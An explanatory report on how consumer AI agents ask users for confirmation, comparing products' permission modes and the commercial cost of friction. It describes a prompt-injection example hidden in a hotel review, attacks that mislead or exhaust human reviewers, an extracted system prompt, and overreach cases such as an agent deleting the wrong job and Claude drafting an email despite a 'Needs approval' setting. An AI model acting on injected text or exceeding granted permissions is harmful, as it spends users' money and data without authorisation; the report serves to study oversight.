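# Commercial incentives and user confirmations in consumer AI agents

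## What is friction in an AI agent, and what is it for?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions for a user. While a chatbot can answer a question about flights, an agent can also open the airline's website, pick a seat and pay. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) explains that an agent usually combines a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with ordinary software that lets it operate outside tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a folder of files. OpenAI released an early consumer agent, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025. Operator read screenshots of a web browser and controlled the mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI offered it for chores such as ordering groceries and booking reservations.

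Friction is anything that makes the user stop, read, decide or wait before the agent acts. Designers of consumer software mostly try to remove it. In an agent it can also be useful, because a stop may be the user's last chance to catch an error before it costs money. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "strategic friction" for mechanisms that make the user think before or while the agent works.

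The company that sells the agent decides how much friction to include and has reasons to keep the amount low. If the agent asks for confirmation after the user has walked away from the screen, the task stays unfinished. This hurts the company more under outcome-based pricing, where it charges for each task the agent completes rather than for each user or for computing used.

### One trip, and the places where the agent could stop

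Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel for the second weekend in March, for under 600 euros.

The agent begins by opening travel sites, and the product could ask for permission even at this step. In Google's Chrome browser, the agent must ask before it visits sites on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). An airline would probably not be on such a list, so the agent would open its site without asking. Next, the agent could show its plan (Friday evening flight, hotel near the centre, estimated total) and wait for the user to accept or change it.

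If the user has an account with the airline, the agent next has to log in. Chrome's agent asks the user before it signs in with a stored password, and the model has no direct access to the password. The booking form then requires a passport number. Michael and Roesner use passport data to show why one rule cannot suit everybody. A rule that lets the agent share the number only with recognised airlines does not work for someone who books through a specialist travel agency, and it is still too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share it.

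At payment, Chrome's agent tries to pause and either gets permission or asks the user to complete the step. Operator worked similarly. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes instructions, from a copy Johann Rehberger had obtained, that told the model to ask before the final step of any task with effects outside the conversation, but not before adding items to a cart. After payment, the agent might also stop before writing to the hotel about a late arrival. If the user's plans change, the user also has a cancellation to confirm, perhaps with a fee.

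With two companies involved, the agent could stop eleven times for one weekend: twice each for site access, login, personal data and payment, and once each for the plan, the message and the cancellation. But the most useful stop may be a question about the user's taste. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try Operator and its rival Manus on tasks that included holiday planning. One participant complained that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza.

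### The forms of friction

A confirmation prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one proposed action. It lets the user catch any error visible in the prompt, such as a wrong date, a wrong recipient or a total that is too high. The user can answer in seconds, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that a conscientious approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier steps and the likely consequences of the next one. An extra prompt doesn't always slow the task down, because an error caught early leaves less work to redo. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants that compared confirmation during a task with confirmation only at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

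With plan approval, the user accepts or changes the whole plan before work starts. This is good at catching a misunderstood goal, though it requires one longer read. It cannot catch mistakes in carrying out the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) states this limit for high-level plans in general. For example, the user may approve "fly out on Friday evening" and the agent may still type the wrong month into the form.

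Static warnings are the fixed notices, shown under many chat windows, that the system can make mistakes. They take almost no effort from the user. They also look the same beside a correct booking and a wrong one, so they can make users generally wary but cannot help them identify a particular error. Mitchell and colleagues object that such notices make users responsible for checking while giving them almost no means to do so.

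Some products hand control back to the user, who types the password or presses the pay button. This gives strong protection at that step, because the agent does not perform it at all. But the user has to do some of the work again, and may not understand why. When Operator asked one of Shome and colleagues' participants to sign in to a slide-making site, she thought it was telling her to make the slides herself: "you're throwing the job back at me". *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) argues for more handovers, including when a web page is trying to manipulate the buyer. A pre-ticked box for travel insurance would be a mild example.

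Operator went further on certain sites, such as email services, by requiring the user to watch. It paused whenever they became inactive or left the page. A user who watches can in principle stop any visible error, but loses most of the benefit of delegating. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes users as idle against their will while the agent works, for a period that is short and hard to predict. Watching is also difficult. Several people in the study by Shome and colleagues wanted to follow the agent's running log but found that the text went by too fast.

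Delays and undo periods give the user time to catch an error without asking for confirmation. A delay postpones the action, as when some email programs wait a few moments before sending a message. An undo period lets the user reverse the action after it happens. Both help only if someone notices the error in time. They also depend on who controls the outcome. The maker of an agent can have it wait before clicking "pay", but cannot force an airline to refund the money.

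### Mistakes, overreach and injected instructions

Prompts exist mainly to limit three risks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes them clearly, though for a coding agent and from the developer's own point of view. (It adds a fourth, a model that pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not then see in practice.)

An honest mistake is an action that the agent gets wrong while trying to do what the user asked, such as booking the right flight for the wrong Friday. In a test reported in the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran an early consumer agent without safeguards on 100 requests resembling those it expected from users, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person, a wrong item in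 a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The test is weak evidence of the error rate today, because the model dates from early 2025 and OpenAI chose the small sample, but it is still a useful example of a mix in which most errors were easy to reverse.

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. For example, a user asks an agent to find a hotel, and the agent books one because the price is about to rise. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and finds it tricky to catch, because the action looks like sensible problem-solving and lacks only the user's authorisation. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a computing job, and the agent picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. An agent could cancel the wrong hotel reservation in the same way if a traveller had two. A confirmation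 prompt suits this risk well because it asks the user, who is the only person who can say whether the action is authorised.

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a page, file or message to redirect the agent. Parker lists user reviews among the places where such text can appear. In the Lisbon example, a hotel review might contain an instruction for any AI system that reads it to send the guest's card details to a certain address. A confirmation before the agent sends anything gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong. That chance shrinks if the attacker also influences what the confirmation displays. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that show the human reviewer harmless-looking summaries or are designed to tire the reviewer with requests.

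### Oversight before, during and after

Oversight is a person's ability to notice, stop or reverse what the agent does, and confirmation prompts are only one part of it. Before the action, the traveller can set a budget, approve a plan or refuse a payment. During the task, they can follow the work log, press pause or take over. Afterwards, they can read the receipt and cancel the room. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found oversight at all three stages among software practitioners, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. How closely the practitioners checked the agent's work varied with risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure.

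Ideally, users' trust in an agent is calibrated, meaning they rely on it to the degree that it is reliable on the task at hand. A traveller who has seen an agent run ten good searches has learned very little about how it handles refunds.

Whether checking afterwards is good enough depends on whether the user can still undo the action, much more than on the number of steps. An agent can load forty pages to compare fares and leave nothing to undo, but a single click on a non-refundable ticket spends money the user can't get back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, lists reversibility first among its tests for when to interrupt the user. It always requires approval for deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, but generally not for reading files or searching the web. Its other tests are whether the action affects other people, how confident the agent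 is about what the user meant, what the action costs and whether it is new in that context. OpenAI similarly graded tasks and actions by potential harm and ease of reversal when it wrote Operator's policy.

Reversibility is harder to judge than these lists suggest, however. An action is reversible in practice only if the user notices the error in time, for example, before a booking's free cancellation period ends. Typing a passport number into a form doesn't buy or delete anything, but the user can't take the number back once the site has it. Reading a web page is harmless in itself, but it is how injected instructions reach the agent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes the workable recommendation that developers explicitly choose a kind of oversight for payments, deletions, passwords and messages, though it need not be the same for each.

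### Permission modes and defaults

Products bundle these choices into permission modes, which are settings that fix which actions the agent may take without the user's confirmation. A cautious mode may require confirmation before every purchase or message. Under automated review, a separate model checks each risky action in the user's place and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. In bypass mode, neither a person nor a model checks actions before they run. The default is the mode that applies if the user doesn't choose one.

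Most people can be expected to keep the default because changing it takes work. They have to know that the setting exists, find it, and judge the risk of the alternatives, usually before anything has gone wrong. By changing the default, a company can therefore change the way many users supervise an agent without persuading any of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a change. From August 14, people on most of the company's individual and team plans who had never picked a mode for the coding agent began new sessions under automated review, while those who had pinned a mode kept it.

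The same announcement gives a reason not to overstate the pull. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in bypass mode, which somebody has to switch on. Programmers, at least, do abandon a default that interrupts them often enough. It is less certain that people booking holidays would look for the setting, because they have less practice with such menus and see fewer prompts.

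### Protection or interruption?

When a company removes a prompt, the user may lose protection or only be spared an interruption. Which of these happens depends on how often the agent would have gone wrong at that point, how often the prompt would have appeared when it did, how often the user would have noticed the error, and how much of the damage would have been irreversible. Multiplying these four factors gives a rough value for the prompt, which can be weighed against the time and attention it takes.

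OpenAI's early figures include five serious errors in 100 tasks. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it (OpenAI reported 94% for a later model). If the 92% rate also applied to those five errors, and users spotted every error they were shown, prompts would stop an average of 4.6 of them. They would stop 2.3 if users spotted half, and about 0.5 if users spotted one in ten.

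OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. Because prompts appeared 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were shown to achieve that reduction. The 92% measures how often the agent asked, not whether users read the prompt. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts, would lower that 98% and make each prompt less useful.

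## How have confirmations in consumer agents changed since 2025?

Only some companies have moved towards asking users for fewer confirmations. Agents that work in a browser still stop before most purchases, as Operator did in January 2025, and Google has added a confirmation to its published list since April 2026. Anthropic has gone furthest in reducing confirmations. It made automated review the default in its coding agent in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its apps.

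The main evidence for these rules is the companies' own help pages, which describe how the products should behave. Michael and Roesner independently tested five agents, but their test covers only Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The browser agents of 2025

Operator asked for approval before a final step such as submitting an order or sending an email, according to an OpenAI statement that Futurism quoted. Users took over the browser to type in passwords and card details. Futurism's *Double Agent* reported that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 with Operator's ability to use websites built in, kept both arrangements.

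OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that the agent would request permission before "taking actions of consequence". According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*, the agent needed active supervision to send an email and would refuse to make a bank transfer. When a task required a login, the agent paused until the user took over its virtual browser, and OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user was in control. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, only the user's initial request counted toward the monthly allowance (40 requests on the Plus plan), so answering the agent's questions did not reduce it.

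Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a browser called Comet with a built-in agent. After an update in late 2025, users could browse for themselves, let Comet browse once, or authorise it to act automatically whenever an opportunity arose. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* adds that the agent paused for explicit permission before logging in, opening personal accounts or completing purchases. Perplexity presented these requests as an improvement, and LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* reported that the company's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announced them. However, Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* describes an "Always Allow" option that an organisation's administrator can enable to let Comet act without the user's confirmation.

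Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, reached the public more slowly. After months of testing, Anthropic opened it to all subscribers to its Max tier on 24 November 2025 and to all paying subscribers on 18 December. The November release included an option called "Follow a plan", which let the user approve a plan and the agent then carry out the whole task within that plan without asking for permission again, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Within the first year of consumer browser agents, users could therefore approve one plan instead of answering a series of separate prompts.

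### What ChatGPT and Chrome ask now

OpenAI has since retired ChatGPT agent. Its replacement, ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July 2026, according to Spur, a software vendor. ChatGPT Work uses a "cloud browser", which runs on a remote computer and keeps going after the user closes their own browser.

At launch, this browser could do less than Operator. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent could not sign in to sites or pay, and a task that needed either stopped. By late November, OpenAI allowed both. At a login page, the agent now pauses and shows the user a secure form after a separate model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The password goes directly to the remote browser, so the agent's model does not receive it. The agent asks for approval in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment.

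Within about four months, OpenAI changed the agent to ask before taking steps that it previously would not take at all. Counting only prompts would make this look like added friction, although the user is delegating more. The agent also stops for logins less often with use, because it stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires.

By default, ChatGPT also asks before it visits a new website. Under "Auto approve", it checks the address itself and asks only if the site seems unsafe. Under "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against, it may open any site. Notebookcheck, which described the same three levels in August, stressed that even on an approved site the agent still has to get each booking and payment confirmed. Connected apps, such as a mailbox, have their own settings. The strictest setting in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* makes ChatGPT ask before it reads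 anything, while another lets it read freely.

Google's Chrome agent, auto browse, leaves more of the last steps to the user. At launch, Google promised that the agent would pause before completing a purchase or posting on social media, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. The current rules, in Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, include more checks. The user reviews a plan and presses a button to start. The agent may then hand the user the final step of making a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. It also stops for sensitive sites and stored passwords, and aims to ask before it sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a form or schedules an event.

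Google's published list of confirmations has grown since April 2026 to include one at the start of a task. Google may have added this confirmation since then or only documented one that already existed.

Google also warns that the agent can make mistakes, such as completing a purchase without permission or asking the user to take over a step that it could normally do.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser stays closest to Operator's original rules. It asks for the user's attention when it buys an item, books a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. On higher-risk sites, such as banking and email, it asks the user to watch or take control.

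Copilot's default also limits which sites the agent can visit. When Microsoft previewed the feature in October 2025, the default "Balanced" mode restricted the agent to a curated list of sites, and the user could approve others. "Strict" mode required approval for every site, as Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) explains. Geek Rewind, a how-to site, describes a third level, "Light", in which the agent acts on most sites without asking first.

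Amazon sells products as well as the agent that buys them, and it asks for approval at different times in different features. Buy for Me, which purchases from other brands' websites, uses an ordinary confirmation prompt. The customer confirms the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page right before the agent places the order on the brand's site.

Auto Buy moves the approval much earlier. A shopper might ask for a pair of headphones at 30% off and tick a box. If the price later falls that far, the agent buys them without asking again. When Modern Retail tested the feature for *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, the fine print gave users 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. A request stays active for up to six months and uses the shopper's default payment and delivery details, according to *Amazon's Rufus Can Now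 Buy Things for You* on the trade blog EcomCrew.

The approval may therefore be months old when Amazon charges the card. By then the shopper may have bought the headphones elsewhere or forgotten the request, and would have a day to notice the order. The damage is limited because each request covers one unit of one product at a price the shopper chose. Amazon still offered the feature in May, when Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) listed it beside Scheduled Actions, which can fill a cart but leave the customer to review it before checkout.

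### Automated review becomes a default

The largest documented change came in coding agents. By default, Claude Code originally required approval for every file write and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default "purposefully conservative" and said it meant users could not start a large task and walk away.

Anthropic released auto mode, its name for automated review, as a research preview for its Team plan on 24 March 2026 (date from AI News Hub's *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls*, 2026). At first, an administrator had to approve it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported, and the programmer then had to switch it on.

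OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex, its own coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking. To act outside the sandbox, for example to edit files elsewhere or visit a new website, it requests approval. With Auto-review on, a second agent answers those requests in the user's place. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, routine actions inside the sandbox get no review, and requests to operate desktop apps still go to the user.

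On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans. Some people who had already chosen another mode were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Business customers on the Enterprise plan or using Claude through a cloud provider still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic added a notice that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

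The October notice affects people who have never programmed. In September, Anthropic had begun to offer the abilities of Cowork, its agent for office work, in any conversation on the Pro and Max plans, so a user who asks Claude for a spreadsheet may start an agent without choosing an agent product. Anthropic's release notes up to 6 November do not mention the rollout of the new default, so it is less certain how many of the other apps had it by then.

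By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, on every plan and through every provider. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, instead start in Manual, the mode in which the agent asks before most actions. Automated runs also start in Manual if nobody has set a mode, and in these runs Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

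Users can return to Manual mode with one keyboard shortcut. They can also switch to auto mode by answering a single prompt, which can remove most of the later ones. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command in Manual mode, one answer approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. When it presents a plan, the approval options include starting work in auto mode.

Auto mode reduces permission requests and also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A reviewing model may detect a dangerous command, but it cannot determine whether a traveller wants one bed or two. If other apps use auto mode in the same way, their agents could skip some of the questions users would find most useful.

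In bypass mode, its loosest setting, Claude Code still prompts the user before running dangerous deletion commands, although the user can turn that prompt off too.

### The rules of Claude in Chrome

The names of Claude in Chrome's modes leave out much of what the modes do. By the beginning of August 2026, Anthropic had renamed "Ask before acting" to "Manually approve" and "Act without asking" to "Skip all approvals". Between them is "Automatically approve", in which the agent checks each action for safety, blocks what it judges unsafe and asks the user when necessary.

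At the end of August, this middle mode was already the default in the newer version of the extension's side panel, which runs as a Cowork session. Max and Team subscribers had that version, and Pro subscribers were due to get it within weeks. So Anthropic had made the change for many users of its browser agent about two months before the October notice.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a "Manually approve" setting that works differently in the classic and Cowork versions of the panel. In the classic panel, the user approves a plan that lists the websites and the approach, and the agent then works within it. The newer Cowork panel has no plan to approve. The agent may ask a question or two, then requests approval for each action, which the user can allow once, allow for the whole website or deny. A careful user of the Cowork panel therefore gets more prompts but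 can no longer correct the overall approach before work begins.

Certain actions need explicit permission regardless of the mode:

- changing permission settings
- granting authorisations
- entering potentially sensitive information into a website.

Anthropic also describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which the agent doesn't pause to ask. Taken literally, this general description conflicts with the specific list. The list presumably overrides it, but the guide does not explain how.

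If a user permanently allows all actions on a site, the agent still asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Some sites require approval for every action.

Anthropic bars the agent from other actions in every mode, even with the user's approval. The agent may not make purchases or other financial transactions, create accounts, handle sensitive card or identity data, execute trades, permanently delete anything or modify system files. It also may not download from untrusted sources, give financial advice or follow instructions found in emails or web pages.

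On the Lisbon trip, Claude in Chrome could compare flights and hotels, but the traveller would have to create any airline account, pay, and probably type in the passport number. For shopping, it can therefore do less on its own than Operator could in January 2025, even though its newer panel shows confirmation prompts less often during a task.

Companies have also changed which actions their agents refuse and which they take after asking. In June 2026, Anthropic still listed permanent deletions, such as emptying the trash, among the actions its agent could take with explicit permission. By the end of August, it had moved them to the prohibited list. This protects users from approving the wrong deletion, but it also prevents them from having the agent permanently clear out a mailbox. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI began allowing payments in its cloud browser after a confirmation, where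 previously they had been unavailable.

Anthropic advises people using its middle mode to stay close and review the work, or to consider going back to manual approval, when a task involves money, messages sent in the user's name or important files. Many people would want an agent for those tasks. The middle mode, which relies on automated review, also uses more of the subscriber's allowance in Chrome than the other modes do.

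### Five agents under test

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the settings of the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in both chat and agent modes. They used clean environments and accounts created for the purpose, and gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder. They then gave each agent a task that its settings should have allowed, repeated it under each setting, and tried to withdraw the permission.

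ChatGPT users could go from very strict control to almost none by switching modes on the same account. In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that fell under a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, which used a remote browser, they found no permissions to set. The agent did things without approval, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in chat mode.

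Michael and Roesner conclude that users had no opportunity to approve or deny the agent's actions in agent mode. On its help page for that mode, OpenAI promised confirmations for high-impact actions. Both accounts may be right if the model determined which actions were serious enough to need confirmation, and opening a mailbox did not qualify. Users had no setting to make confirmations more frequent. The cloud browser that replaced agent mode in July has such a setting, at least for access to websites.

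The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking even when "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval, and when asked, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log is stronger. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

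An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who wanted to be asked every time had already picked the setting that was supposed to ensure that, and the only stricter choice was to block the tool.

Cowork asked for permission before using or deleting files in a folder, but the researchers could not withdraw that permission from a session once granted. New sessions started without it, but reopened sessions kept it, contrary to the warning shown with the original request. Codex disclosed its reviewer more clearly. Auto-review had its own switch, which was off by default, but users could only turn it on for every tool in the session.

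These observations come from a few runs of products that change often, and ChatGPT's agent mode no longer exists. Still, they show that a permission label can be a poor guide to when an agent will ask for confirmation.

### Defaults and limits compared

The table gives the companies' stated rules, supplemented for Amazon, Comet and Codex by the outside reports described above. "Always" may be too strong for some entries. Google says only that its agent "aims to" ask, and in OpenAI's own test, Operator sometimes didn't ask when it should have.

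| Product | Default | Actions that always prompt | Actions never taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser (November 2026) | Asks before each new website | Bookings, payments and other commitments; new sign-ins | Not stated |
| Claude in Chrome (August 2026) | Automated review in the Cowork panel | Entering sensitive information, granting authorisations, changing permission settings | Purchases, new accounts, handling card or ID data, permanent deletions, trades |
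| Gemini in Chrome | User reviews a plan before the start | Messages, forms, data changes, calendar events, sensitive sites, use of saved passwords | May leave final payment, terms of service and new accounts to the user |
| Copilot in Edge | Works on a curated list of sites and asks about others | Purchases, bookings, emails, deleting calendar events | Opening sites that Microsoft's security filter blocks |
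| Amazon Auto Buy | Buys at the target price after one earlier approval | Setting up the request; nothing at the time of purchase | Buying more than one unit per request |
| Comet (late 2025) | User chooses manual browsing, one-time or automatic permission | Logins, personal accounts, purchases | Not stated |
| Claude Code (November 2026) | Automated review | Dangerous deletions in bypass mode, unless the user turns the prompt off | In auto mode, sending code or secrets to outside destinations |
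| Codex (mid-2026) | Asks the user at the edge of the sandbox | Access to desktop apps | Not stated |

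## What does each confirmation cost the company?

A confirmation prompt costs the company money when users abandon the task, take longer to finish it or cannot leave it running unattended. No maker of consumer agents appears to have published the share of tasks that users abandon at a prompt. The closest measurements come from online shops and card payments, where companies have added and removed steps since the 1990s.

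### How a stop becomes lost revenue

Suppose the traveller from the Lisbon example gives the agent its instructions and goes into a two-hour meeting. Five minutes later, the agent has found a flight and asks for permission to pay. If the fare has risen by the time the traveller sees the request, the agent has to search again and the company pays for the computing twice. The traveller may also have lost interest or booked the flight by phone during a break. In either case, a company that earns a fee or commission on completed bookings gets nothing for work it has already paid for.

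Delays add up even when every user answers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 in its sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a programmer. OpenAI's automated reviewer allowed 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

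If each answer took ten seconds (an invented figure), the programmers would have spent two hours answering 720 prompts. If the reviewer judged correctly, only about one in a hundred of them should have been refused. Codex would also have had to wait for somebody to notice each request, and that could easily take longer than answering it.

Confirmations hurt unattended work most, because a single unanswered prompt can stop an overnight job. Cutting the prompts from twenty to one may gain very little if the last one appears at midnight. Trębacz and colleagues write that manual approval often makes long background sessions impossible. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published to promote its own automated review, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which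 are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Amazon's Auto Buy, a consumer product, also needs to run unattended, since it could hardly catch a brief price drop at night if it had to wake the shopper.

### What a retailer gained from one-click buying

Amazon introduced one-click buying in 1997 and patented it two years later. The patent applied only in the United States, so a retailer in Asia was free to launch the same feature in January 2017. Customers who registered could order without filling a cart or re-entering their payment and delivery details. For *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, Unal and Park (2021) obtained the retailer's data on 977 customers who registered in 2017 and 17,229 who had shopped there online in 2016 but had not registered by August 2018.

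Customers chose whether to register, so simply comparing those who did with those who didn't would be misleading. Unal and Park used past behaviour and personal data, such as age, to estimate how likely each customer was to register. They then compared registrants with similar customers who had not registered, before and after the change. Over the following 12 months, registrants spent an estimated 17.4% more than they would have without registering. They ordered 5.1% more often and bought 6.2% more items per order.

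The estimate was higher in the version that Unal and Park later published in *Management Science*, for which Lee (2023) reports an average increase of 28.5%. Unal worked at Amazon by then. The published analysis covers 35 months of data, three more than the earlier one. The large difference between the two estimates is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

Matching on last year's purchases also can't account for customers' upcoming plans. A customer who is about to furnish a new flat, for example, has a reason both to register and to spend more. All 977 registrants kept the feature until the end of the period, so the estimate also doesn't cover anyone who tried it and left.

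The effect of one prompt on one purchase is probably smaller than 17%, because an agent already saves its user the typing and a confirmation usually takes one tap. But much of the change Unal and Park measured happened well before the checkout. Registrants visited the website 18.5% more often, looked at more pages per visit and bought from a wider range of categories. If people treat agents similarly, prompts would reduce the number of tasks users hand over to them. A company could not see that loss by counting the tasks abandoned at a prompt.

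The effect also varied between customers, from almost nothing to 30%. It was small among the retailer's best customers and larger among people who had bought little. People who tended to buy the same products again responded more than those who liked to try new ones. This suggests a prompt would matter more for a weekly grocery order than for a holiday, where most people would want to look at the hotel anyway.

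### Abandoned carts

The cart abandonment rate, often cited in discussions of checkout friction, is a poor guide to the cost of a confirmation, because many shoppers who abandon carts never intended to buy. Baymard Institute's *Cart Abandonment Rate* (2026) puts the rate at 70.22%, an unweighted average of 50 studies with results between 55% and 84%. In a survey by Baymard, which sells research on checkout design, 42% of American online shoppers had at some time abandoned a cart because they were just browsing.

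Other reasons shoppers gave included a long or complicated checkout (17%), having to create an account (18%), and extra costs such as shipping and fees (40%). Each figure is the share of shoppers who had ever left for that reason, not the share of abandoned carts, and one shopper could give several reasons.

Agents would remove much of this friction. The average American checkout displays about 23 form elements, such as fields and tick boxes, and an agent can fill them in, but the extra costs remain. If a prompt shows an €80 luggage fee, some travellers will stop there and be glad they saw it. Simple counts of abandoned tasks include both these travellers and people who forgot to answer, so a company that treats every abandoned task as a failure will overestimate the cost of its prompts.

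### Card payments after Europe's authentication rule

Authentication of card payments is a closer parallel, because it adds a step after the customer has decided to buy. Since September 2019, European Union law has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, though full enforcement came later. The customer must prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a phone. Online shops usually use 3-D Secure, which sends the customer to their bank for this check.

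Ardizzi (2017), in *Innovation in customer authentication methods, card-based internet payments and user experience*, found that two-factor checks may reduce the amount people spend online by card. He used Bank of Italy data from 2011 to 2016, before the rule applied, on about 50 payment providers that handled about 80% of Italy's online credit-card payments. The providers did not adopt the checks at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Ardizzi also mentions PayPal's claim that customers abandoned an additional 40% of transactions after 3-D Secure arrived, but warns that nobody outside PayPal could assess its method.

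Microsoft ran a better-designed test but published less. From September 2019, it tested authentication on a small random share of card payments, including some from its Xbox app. Out-Law's *E-commerce transactions stall when customers asked to authenticate* quotes Dean Jordaan, who ran e-commerce and payments at Microsoft, as saying that "customers abandon checkout at high rates when challenged". He gave no percentages in the article.

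The most useful breakdown comes from Forter, which sells fraud prevention and gains if merchants worry about failed payments. The Paypers' *PSD2 in the UK* reports Forter's finding that customers in the United Kingdom completed 79% of payments sent through 3-D Secure, abandoned 8%, entered wrong details in 11% and hit a technical fault in 2%. Only the abandoned payments are similar to a user ignoring an agent's prompt, because tapping "approve" involves no password to mistype. Even the 8% may overstate the effect of the extra step, since some of these customers would have left without it.

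Larger estimates have circulated more widely. The Paypers reported a forecast based on early tests in which authentication added one to two minutes and customers abandoned 25% of authenticated transactions, compared with single-digit percentages without it. In Payments Industry Intelligence's *SCA*, the consultancy CMSPI estimated that 26% of challenged transactions in Europe were failing in August 2021, and put the potential loss at €82 billion. That is close to 26% of the €320.9 billion in online card payments made in 2019. The loss would be that large only if banks challenged every payment and no customer tried again.

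According to Forter, merchants in the United Kingdom sent only about 10% of transactions through 3-D Secure, so a 21% failure rate would affect about 2% of all transactions. The Paypers also notes that banks wrongly decline some good customers even when no authentication takes place, so the authentication rule did not cause every failure.

Some shops have since reduced the damage by challenging fewer customers. According to Forter's *EMEA Research Report* (2026), the clothing retailer ASOS cut challenges by 83% and held failure and abandonment to 3%, while the travel site GetYourGuide raised the share of visitors who buy by 1.22%. Forter chose both examples to promote its business, but GetYourGuide's gain is notably smaller than the early forecasts of disaster would suggest.

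These figures could be too high or too low for agents. Authentication takes more effort than a tap, so 8% looks high. But someone paying at a shop's online checkout is already at the screen, while an agent's user may have walked away because the product promised to do the work. A consumer agent that asks for confirmation within seconds probably loses fewer customers than a bank check does, but one that asks after forty minutes could lose more.

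The added friction also reduces fraud. *The security of retail payment instruments* (Cologgi, 2023) estimates from Italian supervisory data that strong authentication lowers the risk of fraud by 60% for remote card payments and by 80% for electronic money. The European Commission's *Review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023) cites a contractor's estimate that the rule had one-off costs of more than €5 billion and reduces fraud by almost €1 billion a year. At that rate, the savings would cover the one-off costs in a little over five years, not counting lost sales.

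These reductions do not carry over to an agent's mistakes. Authentication blocks a thief who has a stolen card but not the owner's phone, even if nobody is paying attention. It does not catch a flight on the wrong Friday, because the traveller who approves it is who they claim to be. The Commission describes a similar weakness in authentication, which has little effect when fraudsters trick customers into authorising a payment themselves.

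### What developers say fewer stops are worth

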